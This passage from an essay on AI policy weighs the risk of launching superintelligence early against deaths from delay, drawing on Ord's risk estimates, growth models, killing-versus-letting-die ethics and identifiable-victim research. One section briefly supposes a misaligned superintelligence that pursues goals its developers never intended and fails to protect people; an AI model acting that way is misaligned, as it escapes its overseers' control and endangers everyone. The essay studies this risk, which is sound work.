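Gan traces the rule for weighing these two risks to Damon Binder, who published a simple model in 2021, and to Bostrom. Binder's version covers only humanity's survival, so it leaves out people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

Let *q* be the probability that superintelligence launched today would cause a catastrophe, and *f* the amount by which another year of safety work would lower it. Let *b* be the background hazard, the probability that some other catastrophe happens during that year which safe superintelligence would have prevented. If people launch today, humanity survives with probability 1 − *q*. If they wait, they must first get through the year, so the probability is (1 − *b*)(1 − *q* + *f*). Waiting is better when, very nearly:

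*f* / (1 − *q*) > *b*

People should keep delaying AI as long as the yearly fall in AI risk, divided by the chance that AI goes well, is greater than the yearly background hazard that AI would remove.

Suppose the AI risk is 20%, a year of safety work cuts it by 2 points, and the background hazard is 0.1%. Dividing the 2-point cut by the 80% chance of avoiding the AI risk gives 2.5%, which is more than the background hazard, so waiting is clearly better. Years later the risk is down to 1%, and another year would cut it by only 0.05 points. The same calculation now gives about 0.05%, which is less than the background hazard, so launching is better. If safety work achieves nothing, any background hazard makes waiting a mistake.

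The best time to launch AI also depends on whose survival counts. A government that estimates its own chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1% a year would launch AI earlier than is best for humanity as a whole.

### How large the background hazard is

The best-known estimates of the odds of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) uses Ord's figures to examine whether delaying superintelligence raises or lowers the total risk. The yearly figures below assume that each danger is equally likely to cause a catastrophe in every year of the century.

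| Danger | Ord's odds for the century | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
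| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.02% |

The first five rows add up to about 0.003% a year, or one chance in 31,000. All eight add up to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100, and nearly all of that comes from the last three.

McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. That reduction is about 300 times the yearly danger from the first five rows of the table. If those were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

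He is less sure about the last three rows, which he treats as step risks because they would come with new technologies. Together they add up to about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying AI might lower the total risk if these other step risks are larger than the AI risk, or growing, and that delay would lower it if they are small or shrinking.

That comparison makes hurrying look better than it should, because a one-year delay doesn't expose people to a century of danger. With an AI risk of 50% and a background hazard of 0.09% a year, waiting is better under Binder's condition if a year of safety work cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.05 percentage points. Even if McAleese's guess at that reduction is 20 times too high, a year's delay would roughly break even.

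However, the danger may vary from year to year. If a cheap way to make deadly viruses appears in 2032, a delay from 2031 to 2033 could expose people to much of the century's danger at once. This is the best reason for what McAleese calls reordering, building superintelligence first so that it can protect people from the technologies that follow. But researchers would then have less time to make the superintelligence safe.

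All of these numbers are estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's own warning that his are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) said that the risk from climate change had fallen, while the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. Even if the nuclear risk had doubled, that would add only 0.001 points a year. McAleese's estimate of one point a year is less well supported than any of Ord's figures, and the rate probably won't stay constant, since the last few points of AI risk may be much harder to remove than the first few.

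Ord's odds also leave out disasters that most people would survive. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic of similar severity has about a 2% chance of starting in any year, or about 300,000 expected deaths a year. If superintelligence would prevent half of them, a year's delay would lead to about 150,000 more deaths on average. That is a serious loss, though slightly smaller than the number of deaths from all causes in a single day.

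### Getting through the danger faster

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI-focused investment fund, make a more general case for speed. They argue that stopping technological growth isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist, and that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

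Part of their argument is that faster progress can shorten the time the world spends at risk. Suppose the world must spend 20 years with technology that carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, then 20 years with technology that carries a 0.5% yearly risk, and is safe after that. The yearly risks add up to 12%. If technology advances twice as fast, the more dangerous stage starts after 10 years instead of 20, which may look reckless to people living at the time. But each stage lasts half as long, so the total is 6%.

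As people get richer, they gain less from buying more and have more to lose, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. Risk might then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising and later falling, as pollution has in many industrial countries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, faster growth makes each year more dangerous but shortens the dangerous period, because society gets rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

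The conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out in an earlier version of the paper. The argument about time assumes that the danger depends only on the level of technology and eventually falls towards zero. If the danger never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. The argument applies only if all technologies speed up together. A pause on frontier AI, however, slows one technology and lets work on vaccines continue. The argument about wealth assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger, and that extra consumption matters much less to people as they get richer.

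According to a forum summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 draft because it treated consumption as the source of danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model withstands his criticism. In that model, more advanced technology directly raises the danger unless governments act.

In one example, rapid technological progress can be fatal because safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and don't speed up with it. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely if technology advances slowly enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If it advances too fast, the total grows without limit and a catastrophe becomes certain. Supporters of slowing AI fear that safety research will similarly fail to keep up with the technology.

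Step risk needs separate treatment. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it transition risk and give as one example building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". Suppose that developing technology twice as fast makes each year 2^*ζ* times as dangerous. The development takes half as many years, so:

total step risk at double speed = 2^(*ζ* − 1) × total step risk at normal speed

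If *ζ* is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because people run the same experiments, only sooner. If *ζ* is 2, going twice as fast doubles the total risk. That could happen if running several dangerous experiments at once leaves less time to learn from each.

The December 2025 version, in a passage quoted by the business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), accepts that this effect can limit the safest growth rate. The safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM goes further and concludes that slowing technology usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, since risk "is outrun" rather than waited out. That doesn't follow, because technology can keep advancing at a rate well above zero while frontier AI slows down. And if technology resumes its old path after a one-year pause, the pause adds one year of today's state risk, which is small on Ord's figures.

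### When AI raises the background hazard

AI could increase the background hazard long before anyone builds superintelligence, by helping people make biological weapons or attack the computers that run hospitals and power grids. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A trial that year suggested that one of OpenAI's models had already matched such a team.

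Dangers that continue during a delay can be a reason to hurry. If existing AI has made the world more dangerous, and only much better AI can make it safe again, then Ord's table understates the harm of each year before that better AI arrives. A pause wouldn't take dangerous models away from the people who already have them. If only one country paused, its defenders might also have to protect hospitals and power grids from attackers using stronger models built elsewhere.

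A dangerous period can be a reason for restraint as well as for speed. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* compares the period to a mountain, and if the mountain is very high, staying at the foot may be safer than hurrying over the top. Suppose the danger today is 0.01% a year, and reaching safety means spending 20 years at 0.5%. Those 20 years would be about as dangerous as 1,000 years at today's level. But the comparison supports waiting only if the annual danger is still low, and the experts' answers suggest that it has already started to rise.

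In Gan's model of an AI company, frontier AI is both a state risk and a step risk. Running an AI model is dangerous for as long as it runs, and developing a stronger one adds a further danger, but a pause removes only the danger from development. In his pessimistic scenario, where the risk at full speed is 75%, the first AI model carries a risk of about 0.24% a month. That is nearly 3% a year, about 30 times the total for all the dangers in Ord's table.

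Even so, a pause at the start lowers the total risk in this scenario, though later pauses help less. After about month 16 of 18, a short pause with safety research at its usual level raises the total risk, because the company is already running a very dangerous model and there is little development left that new safety knowledge could make safer.

In the model, the timing of a pause matters even if safety research achieves nothing. A one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later gets through the most dangerous stages faster. Pausing after about month 13 raises the risk. This result assumes that developing stronger models faster doesn't increase the step risk (*ζ* = 1). If *ζ* is higher, faster development after a pause could cancel the benefit.

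### Who else could reduce the danger

The safety argument for speed assumes that superintelligence would do what people want. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, wouldn't protect people from nuclear war or pandemics. Binder's condition accounts for this with the term 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe. If *q* is 50%, hurrying gains only half the protection that a safe system would provide.

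Even a system that follows instructions perfectly might not end the other dangers. It could design weapons for the government that controls it, and rival governments might attack to stop that government from finishing the system. If superintelligence would remove only half of the background hazard, *b* is half as large and the case for hurrying is half as strong.

People can also reduce many of these dangers without AI. Governments have cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, a technique that could one day protect the Earth. McAleese recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. If countries slowed other risky technologies along with AI, a longer delay would be safer, though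 McAleese accepts that getting them to cooperate may be hard.

Some protection is already available against engineered pandemics, the largest identified danger in Ord's table apart from AI. The experts in the 2025 survey thought compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with stronger safeguards on AI models, would bring the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic back down from 1.5% to 0.4%. Governments could require both during a pause.

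## Whether delaying a rescue is a form of killing

Suppose a slowdown delays a cure, and some patients die who would have lived. The third premise is that their deaths matter as much as any others. Some opponents of a slowdown go further and call the people responsible for it killers. Whether that is fair depends on what the people responsible did, and on whether a patient can have a claim to a cure that nobody has invented yet.

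### The charge of murder

The accusation that delaying AI is a form of killing comes from Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it" and can fix many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. He then says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by AI that was "prevented from existing."

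He accuses fewer people of murder here than he seems to. "Any deceleration" would include a company that slows down by choice, but he speaks of murder only where AI was "prevented from existing", which suggests that someone stopped someone else from building it. Later in the manifesto he names deceleration as an enemy, along with the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. He calls that principle "deeply immoral". Yet he also writes that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with an accusation of murder.

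In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis said he loved how well the manifesto agreed with his own book. Others thought Andreessen had gone too far. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said that he "jumps the shark" near the end, and 404 Media accused him of fighting a strawman. David Meyer of Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. His question was more reasonable then than it is now, because Congress has a bill that could take some models away from hospitals.

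Andreessen also had the attention of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due to be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

Other opponents of a slowdown make much the same argument without accusing anyone of murder. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends acceleration largely on the grounds that he expects it to benefit billions of people alive today, including through faster medical progress. wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of existential catastrophe.

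### Killing and letting die

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes two husbands who want their wives dead. Alfred puts cleaning fluid in his wife's coffee. Bert's wife puts cleaning fluid in her own coffee by mistake, and Bert has the antidote but doesn't give it to her. Bert doesn't seem much better than Alfred, even though Alfred kills his wife and Bert only lets his die.

James Rachels used a similar pair of cases to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he maintains that letting people starve when we could save them is just as bad as killing them. If he is right, Andreessen's charge becomes much easier to defend, but it also applies to nearly everyone, including a venture capitalist who funds a video game instead of a malaria laboratory and anyone who has spent money on a holiday instead of giving it to famine relief.

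Most people resist that conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several ways to do so. Shelly Kagan points out that a distinction can matter in general even if it makes no difference in one pair of cases. Warren Quinn thinks killing and letting die differ in what it takes to justify them. A doctor with one dose of antidote and two poisoned patients may let one die to save the other, but she may not kill a healthy visitor to transplant his heart into a patient. Bert looks as bad as Alfred because he has no justification at all.

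Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the chain of events that leads to a death. People do harm when they start such a chain, or keep it going when it would have stopped. They allow harm when they fail to stop it, or when they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it. She thinks the right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than the right to be helped. Regulators don't start cancer or keep it going, so on Foot's account they don't kill the patients whose cure they delay.

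### When someone blocks the rescue

Foot's account leads to a strange result when the obstacle is a safety net. In an example from McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. On Foot's account, the enemy has only removed an obstacle, but most people would say that he killed the jumper.

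McMahan contrasts this with a man whose accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a poor village. The man phones to stop the payment. People in the village die, but he seems only to have let them die. McMahan explains the difference by proposing that withdrawing help counts as letting die if the help was one's own and either had not yet begun to work or needed further effort to continue. The net, by contrast, belonged to the firefighter and would have worked without further help.

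Other philosophers treat preventing a rescue as a separate category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Matthew Hanser considers it no worse than letting die, unless the victim needs something that doesn't belong to the person who withholds it. Timothy Hall also thinks much depends on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing an obstacle between killing and letting die, so people must sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid letting someone die, but less than to avoid killing. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises the possibility that no criteria will fit all our intuitions about such cases.

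Declining to invent a rescue is different again. Suppose a scientist retires early and a cure arrives a year late as a result. Thousands of people die in that year, but unlike Bert, she had no antidote in her pocket, and the patients had no claim to the rest of her working life. We would judge her much more harshly if she had finished the cure and burned her notes, or if she had taken public money to develop it and then walked away.

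### The divers and the untested boat

The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered a real blocked rescue in *Ross v. United States* (1990). In August 1985, a 12-year-old boy, William Ross, fell into Lake Michigan at Waukegan, Illinois. According to the complaint, lifeguards, firefighters and two civilian scuba divers were ready to go in within ten minutes. A county deputy sheriff then ordered everyone to stop, because county policy allowed only the fire department's own divers to attempt a rescue. When the civilians offered to dive at their own risk, the deputy threatened to arrest them and moved his boat into their way. The authorised divers brought William up about half an hour after he fell, and doctors declared him dead the next morning.

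The case had not gone to trial, so the judges assumed that all this was true and that William would have survived without the deputy's order. They dismissed the claim against the city, which had no constitutional duty to rescue anyone. They did not dismiss the claim against the county, because its policy had stopped other people from trying. Later courts citing the Seventh Circuit's decision took it to mean that the deputy violated the Constitution by ordering capable bystanders not to help. American law can therefore treat stopping a rescuer more severely than failing to rescue someone, without calling it murder.

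Ten people are drowning, and the only boat that can reach them is a new, untested design. If it leaves at once, it has a four in five chance of saving all ten. Otherwise it will capsize, drown everyone it has picked up and sink a nearby ferry, killing the 50 people on board. On average, an immediate launch saves eight swimmers and kills ten ferry passengers. A half-hour inspection would cut the chance of an accident to one in fifty, but three of the swimmers would drown in the meantime. An official who orders the inspection can expect to save about seven swimmers and kill one ferry passenger. She therefore makes the right decision, even though three people die waiting for a boat that was ready to leave.

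She would be wrong to order the inspection if it couldn't make the boat any safer, since the three swimmers would then die for nothing. Her decision would also be harder to defend if only volunteers were at risk. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group, made that argument for terminally ill people who wanted drugs that had passed only phase 1 trials. It argued, among other things, that the government was interfering with a rescue. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the patients in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). The FDA Law Blog (2007) reports that the court stressed the drugs' unproven safety rather than their unproven effectiveness. The dissenting judges thought the majority had ignored the special importance of life and of attempts to preserve it.

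The ruling is about the US Constitution, so it doesn't settle the ethical question. The dissent has a good deal of moral force. Dying patients who understand and accept a risk have a much better case for taking it than someone who wants to take the same risk with other people's lives.

| Case | Does the rescue exist? | Does it endanger others? | Have they consented? | Does anyone have a claim to it? |
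|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist who retires | No | No | No one to ask | No |
| Divers at Waukegan | Yes | Only the divers | Yes | The boy has a claim that nobody stop them |
| Experimental drugs | Yes, but unproven | Mainly the patients themselves | Yes | Disputed |
| Untested boat | Yes, but unproven | Yes | No | A weak one, until the boat is safer |
| Future frontier AI | Not yet | Possibly everyone | Mostly not | Not to the invention itself |

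### Where a slowdown fits

A company that pauses its own research is most like the scientist who retires. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, it withheld help that was its own and didn't exist yet. On McMahan's test, that is letting die at most. A company that finished a safe and effective medical model and then withheld it would be closer to Bert. A company that lobbies for a law to slow its rivals as well, as Amodei has done, can't defend itself by saying that it paused only its own research.

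A law that halts frontier training prevents other people from attempting a rescue, which makes it harder to justify than a voluntary pause. McMahan's test doesn't excuse the government, because the laboratories and their computers belong to someone else. But the test is for protection that already exists in some form, like the net, and an undiscovered cure doesn't yet protect anyone. The accusation of killing fits laws that take away working tools much better. Banning a model that hospitals already used safely to find tumours would stop a rescue that was already possible, as sending the divers home would.

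Opponents of a pause can reply that blocking a rescue by force is different from failing to carry one out. A gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient, and a ban on AI research also relies on force. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that governments merely "decline to help" when they forbid something. But the surgeon has a patient on the table and a known operation to perform, and she endangers nobody else. A fire chief who clears the operating theatre because of a gas leak also stops the surgery by force, and whether he is right to do so depends on how dangerous the leak is.

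A citizen who votes for a pause helps to authorise that force, though one vote among millions seldom decides anything. Voters are also among those a catastrophe would kill, and voting is one of the few ways they can accept or refuse that risk. If people who vote for a pause share the blame for a late cure, those who vote against it share the blame for an accident it would have prevented.

Even where a delay comes close to killing, "murder" is the wrong word. Murder normally requires intent to kill or seriously injure someone, or extreme recklessness. Supporters of a pause may foresee that some patients will die, but they don't want them to. Someone who already thinks a pause is wrong may also be quicker to call it killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which people's moral judgements affected whether they classified behaviour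 as doing harm or allowing it.

### If only the deaths count

The cost-of-delay argument doesn't depend on delay being a form of killing. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so for them it doesn't matter whether a delay kills patients or merely lets them die. If a pause leads to a million more deaths than the alternative, they count all of those deaths against it. McMahan sees the appeal of this view, and finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole life.

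People who reject consequentialism should accept much of this too. They can think that killing is worse than letting die and still give moral weight to the people who die. A health minister who delays a vaccine for no good reason has done something terrible, even if the virus caused the deaths.

But without the charge of murder, the argument no longer settles the question. Few people would weigh a murder against its benefits, but a consequentialist has to weigh deaths from delay against deaths from haste, each multiplied by its probability. The label can also distort this comparison. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. Among those told that the safer plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. Among those told that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% did. "Delay costs a million lives"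 and "delay forgoes a million rescues" can likewise describe the same event, so it is better to ask how many people would die under each policy.

### Deaths caused by haste

Meyer's reply in Fortune also raised a more lasting objection by asking about the lives that AI could end. Anyone who calls it murder when regulators cause deaths by delaying AI must also call it murder when developers cause deaths by rushing it.

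Häggström, who is 58, writes in his reply to Bostrom and Amodei that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else on whether Häggström will reach 65 or die in an AI catastrophe first. A 58-year-old with cancer could say something similar about the politicians who might delay a cure.

The two complaints aren't quite equal, and the difference favours caution. On Foot's account, someone who releases a system that kills people starts a new chain of harm, while someone who delays a cure lets an existing one continue. A developer who skipped the available safety checks and launched a system, believing the launch had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, would also come much closer to extreme recklessness than a legislator who ordered those checks.

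Developers might answer that the AI did the killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiona Woollard thinks that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms society hasn't yet established. Still, developers would bear some of the blame, as a zookeeper would for leaving a tiger's cage open.

The distinction between killing and letting die matters more when the expected death tolls are close. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths, and skipping it would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, or 800,000 expected deaths. Counting all deaths equally favours going ahead. If killing needs twice as strong a justification as letting die, the 800,000 count as 1.6 million, and waiting is better. If preventing a rescue is also 1.5 times as bad as letting die, the million deaths from delay count as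 1.5 million, and the two options are nearly tied. Published estimates of the benefits and of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two, so the choice of estimates will usually matter more than how the deaths are classified.

Consent could remove the extra weight against haste. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery suggests how, since surgeons may perform dangerous operations on patients who agree to them. If a launch gave every living person a better chance of a long life, perhaps everyone would have reason to agree. But a surgeon can't operate on a whole town just because the average resident would benefit. A healthy 25-year-old may want to wait for a safer operation. A pause also imposes a choice on people without their consent, since a dying patient who would gladly take the risk has to wait.

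## Unseen statistical victims and visible catastrophe

Most of the people who would die because AI came late are healthy today, and nobody knows who they are. Supporters of faster AI often argue that this makes them easy to ignore, while a catastrophe is easy to imagine. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, calls this the "invisible graveyard" argument in the centre's April 2026 podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. If the argument is right, people who favour a slowdown may be undervaluing the deaths that a slowdown would cause.

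### From a broken window to a missing drug

In an 1850 essay, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat imagined a boy who breaks a shopkeeper's window. The shopkeeper pays a glazier six francs, and onlookers console him by saying that broken windows keep glaziers in work. They can see the glazier's gain but not the loss to the shoemaker, who would have earned the six francs if the window had stayed whole. Bastiat thought bad economists consider only the effects they can see, while good ones also consider those they have to work out.

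The economist Thomas Schelling applied a similar contrast to death in 1968. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, many people will mail small donations to save her. But if hospitals in Massachusetts decline without a sales tax, and slightly more patients die as a result, few people will shed a tear. The girl is an identified victim, while the patients are statistical victims, because people can estimate how many more will die but not which ones. Schelling's essay also helped economists start putting a money value on small reductions in the risk of death.

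Critics of drug regulators argue that the victims of approving a harmful drug are easier to identify than the victims of holding back a good one. When thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, left about 10,000 babies with severe deformities around 1960, their parents eventually learned which drug was responsible. When a good drug is approved late, some patients die of the disease it would have treated, and their families blame the disease rather than the delay. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that he couldn't find any case of Congress investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised its approvals were too frequent to count.

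An official who faces blame for only one of the two mistakes will tend to be too cautious, even if she and everyone else care equally about both groups of patients. She escapes blame for the deaths of statistical victims because nobody can trace those deaths to a decision.

People can sometimes protest against delays that might harm them. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and that month the agency announced quicker procedures for treatments for life-threatening diseases. The activists knew which disease they were fighting and which drugs they wanted to try. Someone who will fall ill in 2040 can't protest like that, because she doesn't know that she will be ill or which treatment a pause might delay.

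### What the experiments found

Schelling's girl differs from his hospital patients in many ways. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) listed four that might matter. An identified victim is more vivid. Her death is more certain if nobody helps. People judge her case after misfortune has struck, not before. And rescuers can save everyone at risk, since she is the only one. In the paper's experiments, only the last difference, the share of the group that people could save, had a clear effect.

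*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tried to separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of knowing anything about them. Some participants kept a sum of money and could give part of it to someone who had lost theirs, known to them only by a number. Those who decided after the number was drawn gave significantly more than those who decided just before. The same pattern appeared in a real appeal for a charity that builds houses. People gave more when they read that the charity had already selected a family than when they read that it would select one, though neither group learned anything about the family.

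The best-known experiments are more realistic but less tightly controlled. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at an American university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others had figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who read about Rokia donated an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for those who read the figures.

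Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In this group, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics about millions hardly changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, with 159 people, participants gave $2.38 when shown Rokia alone, $1.14 when shown the statistics alone, and $1.43 when shown both.

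This result makes it harder to use the effect to argue against slowing AI. Someone who treats two groups inconsistently can become consistent by caring more about one or less about the other. As Small and colleagues point out, there is no correct amount to give, so we can't tell from the gap whether people give too little to statistical victims or too much to Rokia.

The effect has also become doubtful. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. If about half of people donate overall, roughly 52.5% of those who read about an identified victim would donate, compared with 47.5% of the rest. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when an appeal for money showed a photograph of a child in poverty.

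Even that average may be too high, because striking results are easier to publish than null ones. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and corrected for this bias, the correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated two of the Rokia experiments with about 1,000 people. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in what people gave, and the upper end of the uncertainty range was only 0.3%.

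Maier and colleagues asked about imaginary donations, and people can overstate how much they would give. But *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that a review led by René Bekkers of VU Amsterdam found that the effect also didn't hold up in field experiments, which used real money. In 2024, researchers repeated another well-known experiment with 1,835 Americans, who read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details clearly changed how much people said they would give.

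Identified victims seem to stir stronger feelings. The experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that identifying victims raised people's emotions but did not make them more willing to donate. In one case, people were less willing to donate after reading a letter from a cancer patient's parents than after reading about the hospital's work.

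The general claim that people care much less about victims they can't identify now has weak support. Maier and colleagues suggest that the real problem may be insensitivity to scale rather than a preference for one child over millions. On that view, people give about the same to help millions as to help one child, which is still a poor way to respond to millions of deaths.

The argument about regulators holds up better because it depends on who gets the blame. Experiments on gifts of up to $5 can't test that or show how people would vote on a law. In the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans who watched a news story about one poor person were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their poverty, and less likely to hold society responsible, than those who watched a report on poverty in general. A story about one person can apparently weaken support for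 a public remedy.

### Who is unseen in the AI case?

In the drug case, people can see the patients a drug harms but not those harmed by delaying it. With AI, it is less clear which victims are unseen, because neither the deaths from a slowdown nor the deaths from a catastrophe have happened yet.

If a pause delays a cure that would have worked, people can be fairly sure that some patients will die, but not which ones. Human extinction from AI may never happen, but it would kill everyone, so its possible victims can be named now. A reader can include her own children, though she can also imagine one of them getting leukaemia. The victims of a smaller AI disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, would be statistical, like those of a delayed cure.

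| Group | Can people identify them? | How easy are they to picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom existing AI could help now | Often | Easy, but a frontier pause would leave most of these tools in use |
| Patients who would die later because a cure came late | No | Easy, because the diseases are familiar |
| Victims of an AI catastrophe | Only if it kills everyone | Easy as fiction, harder as a real event |
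| People saved by a precaution that worked | No, even afterwards | Very hard, because nothing happens |

Personal stories make the victims of delay much easier to picture. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who doubts that superintelligence would cure cancer, lost her father to the disease and told the Center for Humane Technology that the promise of a cure reminds everyone of their own loss. Amodei also writes about his father. Such stories can mislead, because a patient dying today is probably not someone a pause would harm.

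Catastrophes can attract more fear than their death tolls justify, and nuclear power is one example. The biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026) that images of explosions, poisoned land and mutants overshadowed its benefits. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the country's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants polluted the air. Few Germans could have named any of the victims, which makes this strong evidence that a visible disaster can lead a country to accept unseen deaths.

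People turned against nuclear reactors after seeing accidents, but they often neglect disasters that haven't happened yet. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters could see families receiving relief, but not which houses would have flooded without preparation.

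Someone who prevents an AI catastrophe would have the same problem. If safety checks delay a model for six months and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the checks prevented a disaster or wasted the time. The company can measure its lost sales and its customers know they are waiting, but the people the checks may have saved don't know whether they were in danger.

The argument about blame also works differently if everyone might die. A drug regulator is cautious partly because patients, journalists and members of Congress will still be there to criticise a bad approval. Nobody would be left to blame anyone after human extinction. Someone who mainly wants to avoid blame might therefore worry too much about a small AI accident and too little about extinction, and might care more about next year's revenue than about either risk.

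Biases about numbers can favour either side of the debate. If people respond about equally to a thousand deaths and a billion, they will undervalue extinction most, because it is the larger loss. If they respond mainly to the share of a group that is at risk, as Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments suggest, extinction may frighten them more than the same expected number of deaths from disease, because it would kill everyone.

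Nobody has measured how strong these tendencies are in people's views about AI, so we can't reliably add them up. Even a proven bias would show only why someone holds a view, and people who fear AI because of films may still be right about the danger.

Some philosophers also deny that favouring identified people is always a mistake. Johann Frick argues that a policy should be judged by whether it is a good bet for each person it affects. A vaccine that will kill one child in a million may be a good bet for every child, since each is far more likely to die without it. Parents could reasonably refuse the same vaccine if they knew their own child was the one it would kill. Applied to AI, this test favours a pause or a launch depending on how large the risks are.

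### A professor who might benefit from a cure

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who uses AI in medical research, could herself suffer if a cancer cure comes late. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of several cancers. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. Carriers of her mutation have a one in four chance of developing breast cancer by 40. Her mother, also a carrier, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45.

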